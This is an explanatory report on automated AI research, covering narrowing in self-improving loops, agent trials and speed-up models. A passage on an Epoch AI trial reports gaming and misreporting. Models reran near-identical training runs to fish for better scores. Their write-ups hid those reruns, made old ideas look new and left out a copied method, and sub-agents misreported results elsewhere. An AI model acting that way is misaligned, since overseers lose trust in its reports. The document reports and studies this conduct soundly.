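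Nearly all of the narrowing happened between the first and second of five rounds. With 8-billion-parameter models, the solver's average score on the proposed problems rose from 0.71 to 0.92. The loop discards a problem as too easy if the solver scores above 0.7 on it. By the last round, only 6.4% of the problems fell inside the useful range.

R-Zero penalises questions that share wording with others in the same batch. Its proposer still kept writing questions from a small set of templates, and measures of repeated wording barely changed, so those measures alone would not have revealed the problem.

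To counter this, Dineen and colleagues ban a random 15% or 25% of the model's vocabulary while the proposer writes, and change the banned words in every batch. A template that depends on particular words then stops working reliably. With the 8-billion-parameter models and a 25% ban, the share of problems in the useful range rose to 17.6%, and the solver's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 39.4% to 43.8%.

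To separate the effect of the problems from the effect of the loop, the researchers trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each final set, keeping only problems whose answers another model had confirmed. Average benchmark scores were 41.3% after training on the more varied set and 38.2% after training on the ordinary one. Some of the benchmarks are very small competitions, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

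The remedy also has limits. In the loop with 4-billion-parameter models, the 15% ban raised average accuracy by one point, but the 25% ban lowered it by almost two, probably because a small model has fewer other ways to say the same thing. Making the proposer's choices more random failed, and at high settings the proposer couldn't produce enough valid questions to finish the first round.

### Keeping weaker ancestors

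Selection can reduce the variety of approaches in a loop even if nobody retrains the model. A loop that builds only on its top scorer discards approaches that start badly but could later overtake it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that edits its own program, avoids this by keeping an archive of earlier versions and building on those too.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started the archive with one simple agent. In each of 80 steps, the system chose a parent, which read the logs of its own failures, proposed a new feature and edited a copy of its code. The underlying language model stayed the same throughout. The new agent entered the archive if it ran and could still edit programs, whatever its score. Agents with high scores and few offspring were most likely to be chosen as parents, but any agent in the archive could be chosen.

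The experiments used SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, and Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
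| Always edits the latest agent, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version with no archive made almost no progress, but this exaggerates the value of variety because that version also can't undo a bad edit. The version that always edits the best agent is a fairer test, since it can undo a bad edit but never tries a weaker branch. It finished 10 points behind the full system on SWE-bench and 8 behind on Polyglot.

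The eight-point difference on Polyglot is only four tasks, because the search used 50. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so luck in the full system's run probably doesn't explain the difference, though the simpler version's result may also vary. The history of the best SWE-bench agent supports the idea directly, because two of its ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a search that always edited the top scorer would have skipped them.

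Selection also inflated the scores. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, which is still more than double the starting agent's 14.2%. The experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, and a more capable model might need fewer detours in the search.

### Searching for quality and variety together

Quality-diversity search makes variety an explicit goal. Its best-known method, MAP-Elites, is the basis for AlphaEvolve's practice of keeping the best program of each type. A mediocre candidate can therefore survive and later lead to something better. *IDEAgent* (2026) applies quality-diversity search to research ideas. It argues that optimising for quality alone produces near-duplicates, while optimising for diversity alone produces many trivial or unsound ideas.

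*Heuresis* (2026) is the most thorough test so far, and it scored quality, diversity and novelty separately. It compared six methods of searching for machine-learning ideas. One always built on the best result, two used archives, one evolved several separate populations, and two steered away from earlier work. The six methods produced 3,222 scored runs across three research areas.

Different search methods produced ideas with different mixes of quality, diversity and novelty, but no method produced ideas that were both newer and better than those from the others. No idea was rated "Original", and only a few were rated as having only "Minor Similarity" to earlier work. Only one of these more novel ideas reached the top ten for quality in any area. "Original" may be a hard standard, since most human papers also build on known methods. The small overlap between novelty and quality is more informative,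 because it suggests that an archive can preserve variety without supplying good new ideas.

Search can still be useful. Si and colleagues also tried an evolutionary search on their two research problems, without training the model that proposed ideas, and it beat generating the same number of ideas independently. At first, half of the new ideas in each round combined earlier successes, and the other half had to differ completely from a sample of past ideas.

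When the task was training a model to solve mathematics questions, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student result in a Stanford course that set the same task. When the task was training a small language model quickly, the search cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. Two of the three models tested stopped improving early. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found a good simplification on the first task and spent the later rounds tuning it.

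### When cheap sampling is enough

A loop may not need much variety if attempts are cheap. It needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of producing an approach that appears in 1% of attempts, and about 30,000 for one that appears in 0.01%. Both are affordable at a few cents per attempt.

The 2026 results in mathematics support this argument. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture used a construction that was new to a specialist, so the model found an unfamiliar approach despite its preference for familiar ones. A single unusual proof is enough to solve a problem, however rare it is among the attempts. But people gave the model thousands of different problems, and a loop that chose its own topics would have to produce that variety itself.

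Sampling also needs a reliable way to recognise the rare success. A proof checker can pick one valid proof out of 10,000 attempts, but if only one of 10,000 ideas were good, a judge that approves 20% of bad ideas would pass about 2,000 bad ones. Some searches are too slow to produce that many attempts. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to produce 80 agents on SWE-bench.

No amount of sampling can find an answer that the model would never give. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a training method that protects problems the starting model could only just solve. Most of the method's benefit came from keeping those problems solvable, and expanding the set of problems a model can solve still required something else, such as search, tools or another model's solutions. When sampling takes little compute, it can make up for approaches becoming rare, but it works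 best if the loop preserves those approaches.

### Whether a loop can game a measure of variety

A diversity score only approximates useful variety, so a loop can raise the score without producing more useful variety. For example, R-Zero's proposer avoided a penalty on repeated wording while reusing the same templates.

Some measures of variety can also miss duplicates. Suppose a loop writes 50 copies of each of two ideas that are a distance of 1 apart. The average distance between pairs is about 0.5, the same as for 100 different ideas that are all 0.5 apart. The effective number of ideas is 2 in the first case and, if each idea counts as distinct, 100 in the second.

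Even a good measure may count mistakes as variety. In Dineen and colleagues' experiment with 8-billion-parameter models, banning words raised the Vendi score by about 15 effective question types. The gain was 7.5 among questions that made sense and only 2.8 among those with correct answers, so the extra variety was real, but much of it came from flawed questions. Measuring variety only among candidates that pass a separate quality check makes it harder to inflate the score with flawed ones, but the check has to be reliable.

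### Whether human researchers narrow in the same way

Human research communities also follow fashions and pass on habits. Generations of Go players avoided a good move by convention until AlphaGo played it as Move 37. Researchers may also miss a promising combination of ideas because no group has the right mix of skills to think of it, and a model trained on their papers can miss it too.

Two of Tang and Yang's other findings are harder to interpret. AI ideas covered 28.5% of the most common keywords in the next year's papers, compared with 36.5% for human follow-on work, and they resembled papers with fewer citations. Ideas score higher on both measures when they are close to what people went on to study or cite, so a system that explored neglected directions could also score badly. The finding that AI ideas stay close to their starting papers is better evidence of narrowness because it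 doesn't depend on what later became popular.

Human researchers have some protection against narrowing because they train in different places, work with different equipment and data, and often have a career stake in proving each other wrong. A thousand copies of one model have none of these differences unless someone builds them in. Developers could give the agents in a loop different models, data and tools, but if one judge ranks all their work, selection can still narrow it to the same few ideas.

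## Who chooses the research questions

People chose the question in almost every success described so far. They wrote AlphaEvolve's evaluators, picked the open problems that OpenAI gave its model, and set the objective for A-Evolve-Training. A loop that ran without people would have to choose its own questions, which takes several abilities that can fail separately.

### Judging, generating and dropping questions

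Judging a direction that somebody has already proposed is the easiest part of direction-setting to study. Researchers can show a judge two proposals, ask which deserves the computing time, and compare the answer with expert opinion or later results. SoundnessBench tests one piece of this. Because judging proposals is a grading problem, models could be bad at it now and become good at it later, and tests would detect the change.

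A loop also has to generate research questions. If none of 100 proposals contains the right question, even a perfect judge can only pick the best of the wrong ones, and the scores won't show that the right one is missing. Generating more candidates helps in a proof search, where every attempt aims to prove the same statement. A search for research questions has no such fixed target, and there is no agreed way to measure how much of the range of possible questions a loop has covered.

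Finally, a system that grades its own research has to detect when a question is no longer worth pursuing. Suppose it is raising a model's benchmark score from 96% to 97%, and the answer key is wrong on the other 3% of items. The grades are accurate and still rising, but they only measure how well the system answers the question, so they can't show that there is little left to gain from it. A scheduled review could grade the question itself, which would solve part of the problem. Someone would still have to decide what to compare the question with, because a project is worth dropping only if there is something better to do.

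Chen and colleagues similarly divide the problem into verification and the earlier choice of what deserves evaluation. Their ranking of evaluators covers only verification. They acknowledge that their classification of the field takes every system's objective as given. It records what a system improves and who checks the result, but not whether the criterion is still the right one. Some systems they surveyed get better from one project to the next without accumulating knowledge of how to do research, a problem called "scientific amnesia". They found no measurement of the opposite ability, applying a way of working to a new kind of question.

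### Interestingness as compression progress

There is a formal proposal for how a system could choose its own questions. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who devised the Gödel machine, argued that a curious agent should look for data that it will soon be able to compress better. Compressing data means describing it in fewer bits by using a pattern. Let h be everything the agent has observed, and C(p, h) the number of bits it needs to describe h with a model p, counting the bits for the model itself. If learning changes the model from pₜ to pₜ₊₁, then

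compression progress = C(pₜ, h) − C(pₜ₊₁, h)

A question is interesting if the agent expects to make a lot of progress by studying it. Random noise might take 1,000 bits to encode before study and 1,000 after, so the progress is zero, however surprising each new number is. Progress is also zero for a pattern the agent already knows, which takes 10 bits before and 10 after. A sequence with a hidden rule might go from 1,000 bits to 400, for a progress of 600. Once the agent has learned the rule, the sequence stops being interesting. Unlike ordinary grades, this measure therefore gives the agent a reason to move on to another question.

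To use it, the agent has to predict its progress before doing the work. Suppose question A takes one hour and has a 50% chance of saving 100 bits, while question B takes ten hours and has a 5% chance of saving 2,000. B has higher expected savings, 100 bits compared with 50, but A saves more per hour, 50 bits compared with 10. An agent that accounts for time will keep choosing small questions for as long as it can find them. It also has little basis for the 5% estimate, because it has rarely tried anything like B.

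A more serious objection is that bits measure how much data a pattern explains, which may have little to do with how much the pattern matters. Suppose a loop has ten million lines of server logs and the records of 40 patients. A rule that saves 0.01 bits on each log line saves 100,000 bits. A rule that saves 5 bits on each patient saves only 200, so it scores 500 times lower even if it explains why a drug fails. The agent would therefore favor questions about whatever people have recorded most.

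The same worry applies to any loop that needs a score to choose its questions, since it will tend to pick questions that already have one. Human researchers do this too, for example when they work on a benchmark mainly because it exists. A designer could weight each bit by its importance, but then the weights would determine the direction of the research, and someone would have to supply them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

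Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, describes a direct test of whether models can choose the next step in an investigation. The company took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a point where the researcher took a detour before getting back on course. Various Claude models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step.

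In 129 moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the judge preferred the suggestion of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it did so 64% of the time. Anthropic uses the human choice as a fixed baseline for comparing models, and says the result doesn't show that the model had overtaken the researchers, because the test only included bad human choices. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, according to a footnote.

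The two results allow a rough calculation. If a share w of a researcher's decisions are weak and the rest are strong, the model has the better suggestion in this share of cases:

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

This exceeds one half only when w is above 0.68, so the model would beat the researcher overall only if the researcher chose badly more than two-thirds of the time. The true threshold could be quite different, because the calculation leaves out middling decisions and Anthropic doesn't break down the 20% figure by model.

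With 129 moments, each percentage is uncertain by about 8 points either way. The rise from 51% to 64% is probably real, but its size is unclear. Anthropic ran the second set of moments to check the judge for bias, and the low figure suggests that the judge doesn't simply prefer whatever Claude proposes. A larger limit is that the researcher had already decided the crash was worth investigating, so the models were choosing only how to pursue a goal someone else had set.

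In an April 2026 project described in the same essay, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing, although the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Much of the difficulty of an open question is in finding a way to score progress on it.

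Anthropic's staff also report a surge of new ideas and projects, far more than the company can pursue. At least where people prompt AI systems and judge their work, ideas seem less scarce than good ways to choose among them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports what the company's researchers use agents for. It sorts the agents' output using a taxonomy from the research organisation Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases and more than sixty tasks. The first phase is deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text they produced.

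The amount of text is a poor measure of decisions, though. A researcher can choose a project in one sentence, while the code for it runs to thousands of lines. So even if agents did all the planning, it would be a small share of the output.

The figures on human intervention are more informative. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. A success rate alone would therefore overstate what the agents could do unsupervised. But OpenAI doesn't describe the interventions, which could range from telling an agent where to find a file to telling it that it is answering the wrong question. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

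OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. It also says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have a fuller automated researcher by March 2028.

### Two unpublished questions

Company figures describe agents working alongside people. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do with a research question on their own. The study used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote each paper supplied a main question from it without hinting at promising approaches. An agent then had six days to write its own paper, and the same researchers graded it as they would a conference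 submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured, and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ in kind from earlier data, for a type of model that makes predictions from tables. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with $3,000 of model use, separate GPU credits and full web access. They could check their remaining time and money, start sub-agents, and send drafts to several AI reviewers.

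The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents debugged rented GPUs and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early approaches. Neither the engineering nor the opening ideas, then, caused the rejections.

The agents went wrong in deciding which of these ideas to keep. The persona agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It tried one, saw some positive results, and settled on it after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, after small tests on data with artificial changes. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying another approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, said that concluding no signal would work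 because a few had failed was a "proof by example" fallacy.

Across about fifteen rounds of revision, the two agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents responded with caveats and narrower claims. Neither started again, although each could have given the question to a fresh sub-agent without the failed work in its context. Both agents also gave too much weight to the verdict of one outside reviewing tool that was more lenient than the rest.

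The agents' grades were roughly right, but a run of bad ones still didn't lead them to start over. This is good evidence that agents need more than a grade to drop a research direction. Better grading might have helped somewhat, because the AI reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, and it listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones. Both papers were poor, so the trial also doesn't show whether the reviewer recognises quality or just rejects everything.

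Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have little sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text by people who work far more slowly. The researchers found no significant reward hacking. The agents tended to give up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agents caught five cases of a sub-agent misreporting results.

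Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to check whether the software around the model had caused the earlier failures. This agent did find a real dataset, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and began testing one at scale only when most of the money was gone. It explored for too long, whereas the earlier agents had stopped exploring too soon, and it also failed to produce a new contribution.

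Two questions and a handful of runs are too few to give a success rate. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way, so they may have been hard to please. No person attempted either question in six days, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from the deadline. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, which may have encouraged the negative result. Both models now have several successors.

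The team also has a stake in the debate. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for their view that recursive self-improvement is unlikely to lead to runaway superintelligence soon. They want people who disagree to join future trials. In this trial, twelve collaborators recorded predictions beforehand. Their median estimate of the agents' chance of getting at least a weak accept was 30%. Of the 11 who answered another question, 9 expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which did not happen.

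The collaborators still disagree about why the agents failed. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others think the agents became locked into an early belief. A loop could address the second problem by regularly starting fresh agents on the same question, but this wouldn't fix a lack of creativity, because the fresh agents would lack it too.

### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI trial with a firmer standard of comparison. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

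On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, and counting only the legitimate part of the method, the gain was 15% of SDPO's. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models wrote up their work as a success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good result more likely by chance. If such runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will score about 1.5 points above the average without any improvement. The models' transcripts show that they understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also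 made old ideas look new.

Kirgis and colleagues' agents were much more candid about their failures than Epoch AI's models. Their different targets may explain some of the difference. Epoch AI's models had a number to beat, and reruns could raise their scores. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were writing for reviewers, who tend to reward honest caveats. With so few runs, the difference could also come from the models or their instructions.

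Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished, and they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO, which its write-up didn't mention. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative results, although its inventors had already shown that it worked. Fable 5 couldn't match the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

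Finding the right idea was therefore only part of the difficulty. An agent that can't make a good idea work is likely to conclude that the idea is bad, as Fable 5.1 did. A loop with this weakness would abandon good directions even if it judged every proposal perfectly before testing it. This should happen less as agents get better at carrying out experiments, even if their taste doesn't improve.

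The trial covers one method in one area. The comparison is also harsh on the AI, because Epoch AI chose a human project that had succeeded, and many projects with the same budget fail. Epoch AI didn't test how often human researchers do better than 15% when given the same task and the same 3,000 GPU-hours.

There is less evidence about the newest models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 it tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports on 25 machine-learning challenges in which agents have 12 hours to develop their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target. Neither result distinguishes poor choices of direction from poor execution.

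### Where human direction helps

If agents do better with direction from people, it is useful to know what kind of direction helps. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent create benchmarks for other research agents and varied how much a person told it. Creating a benchmark is close to choosing a research question, because it means deciding what is worth measuring.

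The agent, which ran on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, wrote ten tasks and revised them over ten rounds. After each round, AI solvers attempted the tasks and the agent received their scores. A low score could mean that the benchmark was harder or that its tasks were impossible, so AI judges checked whether each version was correct, feasible and useful. The judges caught one draft whose supporting files gave away the answers, and another built on textbook bugs that the solvers had probably memorised.

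The table shows the solvers' scores out of 100 on the best version of each benchmark. With human direction, the agent built a test of whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Nemotron and Claude Opus 5 were not used in the revisions.

| What the person supplied | Muse Spark | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the agent chose the topic) | 90 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence on what to test | 84.4 | 81 | 83.1 |
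| Detailed instructions and chosen sources | 43.5 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

Giving the agent a one-sentence topic made little difference to the scores of two of the three solvers, while giving it detailed instructions roughly halved them. Detailed instructions had a smaller effect in another benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, where Claude Opus 5 scored 90.7 when the agent got one sentence and 84.4 when it got detailed instructions.

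Li and colleagues also tested advice given partway through a run. They let an agent work alone for five rounds on a benchmark of bugs that quietly make training worse, then split the run into two copies. The copy that received further human guidance ended with a harder benchmark than the copy that continued alone.

In these results, naming a topic in one sentence helped little. Most of the benefit came from working out what the topic should mean in practice, including which evidence to use and what a good answer would contain. Someone who gives a loop a one-line goal may therefore be leaving it to set most of the research direction, which complicates the idea that people supply the question and agents can do the rest.

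The comparison has several weaknesses. The row with no human input comes from a single run on a topic the agent picked. The detailed setting added hand-picked sources as well as instructions, so it is unclear which helped more. Muse Spark also judged its own benchmarks. Difficulty is much easier to measure than usefulness, so a person who made the tasks harder may not have made them more useful. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve.

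### A disputed discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found an unusual enzyme system in the DNA of viruses, with a pattern like the one behind CRISPR gene editing. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes the company's claim that this happened "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic's biologists had asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, which were then narrowed to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking reverse transcriptase.

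On that account, people chose the family of enzymes and let the agents decide what was interesting within it. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, questions this. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years without publishing, and had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. He wants to know whether Claude reached the result through its own reasoning or had guidance that drew partly on his work. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them.

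Anthropic didn't publish the exact prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much "high-level direction" covered. Records of how 3,500 enzymes were narrowed to 20 would be especially useful, because they could show whether people or agents decided what deserved attention. If Anthropic's account is right, the overlap with Mestre's work is mild evidence that the agents have good taste, since specialists had independently thought the system worth years of study. If people steered the narrowing, the result is mainly evidence that agents can search quickly. Anthropic's researchers haven't established what the system does, so it's hard to say how good the choice was.

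### Records of dead ends

An AI research loop that keeps a record of its failures should waste less effort. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 24,008 agent runs on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the cost. Published papers usually leave failures out, so an agent that learns from papers has to rediscover each dead end.

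Liu and colleagues propose replacing the research paper with a package of files that agents can use directly. It contains the claims, the code, the raw results and a branching map of the project. For each dead end, the map gives the hypothesis, how it failed and what the researchers learned. Liu and colleagues tested the package on five open-ended tasks in which an agent tries to improve on earlier results. The records of failure sped up progress, but they could also keep a capable agent from looking beyond what earlier runs had tried. How much this happened depended on the agent's abilities.

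One reason may be that a record of failure combines an observation with a conclusion. The observation that a method scored 0.4 on a certain dataset will remain true, but the conclusion that the method doesn't work may turn out to be false with more data, better code or a stronger model. In the shadow evaluation, the agent that rejected six approaches in 14 hours would have recorded six such conclusions, all based on weak tests. Fable 5.1 would have recorded SDPO as a dead end.

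Recording the conditions of each test and rerunning failed tests when those conditions change should help. Some agents could also work without access to the records. They would repeat known mistakes, but they might succeed where an earlier agent gave up too soon.

### Whether research taste can be trained

In its essay, Anthropic suggests that models may acquire "research taste" just as they acquired other abilities they once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny. It also argues that progress seldom depends on flashes of insight and comes mostly from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. But Anthropic admits that more computing power and data may never produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

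Training data for research taste is starting to accumulate. Liu and colleagues point out that whenever a researcher accepts, rejects or revises an agent's suggestion, the session records a preference about what makes good research. Millions of such choices could train a model to predict what a researcher would do next. But people sometimes choose badly, and a model that imitated the researchers in Anthropic's 129 moments would have learned to take the same detours.

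Research outcomes would be a better training signal, but they take longer to observe. A model learning to write code gets feedback within seconds, while a choice of research programme may take years to prove right. Nobody observes what the rejected programmes would have produced, either. Citations and conference decisions are available sooner, but they are proxies, and a model trained on them could learn to follow fashion. Small research decisions have faster feedback, so models may get better at choosing the next experiment sooner than at choosing a field.

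Some people who say that goals must come from humans are predicting that models won't learn to set good directions, and better models could prove them wrong. Others argue that a question's value depends on what people need or want to understand, so a system can't judge it correctly without reference to people. Better models wouldn't refute this argument, because even a model that predicted perfectly what people would want to know would still be taking its goals from them. People could also want to keep the decision for themselves even if a model would make it well.

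Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue for building AI to do research with people instead of without them. They think this would be faster because people and models have different strengths. Past advances needed both new data and new methods. For example, the AlexNet image-recognition network depended on the large ImageNet dataset, and researchers took many wrong turns before such successes. Models that help people through that process should bring the next advance sooner.

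Weston and Foerster also expect research collaboration between people and AI to be safer. An autonomous system might pursue a version of "solving AI" that leaves out human needs, and people who take part at every stage have more chances to notice this. They therefore want developers to train and test models specifically for research collaboration, starting with joint work on identifying problems. They don't expect general improvements in models to provide enough of this skill.

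Their paper is a position paper with no experiments. Its claim about safety could also hold without its claim about speed. If agents learn to choose directions as well as researchers do, waiting for people will slow the work down, and the case for involving them will have to rest on safety and on who ought to decide. Human involvement also offers little protection if people approve directions they no longer have time to understand.

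Li and colleagues, whose team includes Weston, found that human direction helped their agent build harder benchmarks, which provides some support for the claim about speed. They didn't test safety. They also developed a way to train agents to work with people, using simulated humans in place of real ones during reinforcement learning. This makes practice far cheaper, but a simulated human is another learned judge, so an agent could get better at satisfying it without getting better at finding out what real researchers want to know.

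## What the constraints imply for the speed of AI progress

If people still have to choose the questions and check the results, the time this takes limits how much AI research can speed up. How much this matters depends on their share of the work and on what else the research has to wait for.

### When people do 5% of the work

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. People must do 5 days of the work, and AI systems can do the other 95 days' work ten times faster. The project then takes 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 days, so it runs about 6.9 times faster. In general, if a share h of the work stays at human speed and the rest runs s times faster,

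speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. However large s becomes, the speed-up can't pass 1/h, which is 20 when h is 5%.

| Share that people must do | Rest runs 10 times faster | Rest runs 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

As the other steps get faster, even a small amount of human work takes up a growing share of the total time. In the example, people account for five of the 14.5 days, or about a third. If the agents ran 100 times faster, those five days would be 84% of the total, and cutting one of them would save more time than making the agents another ten times faster.

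The formula assumes that the human share of the work stays at 5%, but it may change. If models learned to do four of the five days of human work as fast as they do the rest, the speed-up would rise from 6.9 to 9.2. But the human share could also grow, because faster agents produce more for people to check. If checking took ten days instead of five, the speed-up would fall to 5.1.

It also assumes that people and agents take turns. In practice, agents can work on one project while people think about another, so no one has to wait. The limit remains, because each project still takes five days of somebody's time, but this overlap means a company could get more done by hiring more people to choose and check.

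The last assumption is that people keep doing the same kind of project. When experiments take little time and compute, trying ten ideas may be quicker than choosing among them, so some of the human work is no longer needed, even though no model has learned to do it.

### Compute as the other input

Experiments also need chips, and faster thinking doesn't supply more of them. Economists often describe work that needs two inputs with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on compute and labour, it is

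Y = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, C is compute, and L is research labour by both people and AI systems. All three start at 1. The elasticity σ measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If σ is high, careful thought can make up for running fewer experiments. If it is close to zero, adding researchers without adding compute increases output very little.

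At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the function becomes 1 / (½/C + ½/L). With compute held at 1, this is Amdahl's law again, where half of the work cannot be sped up. Ten times the labour multiplies output by 1.8, and even unlimited labour would only double output.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 16 |
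| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | No limit |

A fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on output when the elasticity is below 1, which makes compute and labour complements. There is no ceiling above 1, where they are substitutes. Output can stay well below the ceiling even after a large increase in labour. At an elasticity of 0.8, a thousand times the labour would get only about halfway to the limit of 16. The ceiling also depends on the weights. If compute had a weight of a quarter instead of a half, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 4.

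So a forecast can depend heavily on σ, and nobody has measured it well. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their baseline specification, which uses the companies' total research compute, suggested that compute and labour are substitutes. Their second specification suggested that they are complements when compute is measured relative to the size of the leading models, which is closer to counting how many large experiments a company can run.

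The disagreement is about whether small experiments can substitute for full-scale ones. Companies' compute has grown enormously, but so have their models, so the number of full-scale experiments has grown much less. If testing a method in small models shows what it will do in a large one, the baseline is the better guide. If the ranking of methods often changes as models grow, as it does for methods A and B in the earlier example, the second specification is better. Four companies' histories can't settle this, particularly because humans did nearly all of the labour.

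Ten times as many agents may provide much less than ten times the labour, since copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. But companies keep adding compute by buying chips, and a more efficient training method lets them run more experiments on the chips they have.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most figures on how much AI speeds up AI research come from AI companies themselves. The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October.

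Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code written, and records of spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic didn't offer. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR measured Anthropic's progress mainly with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

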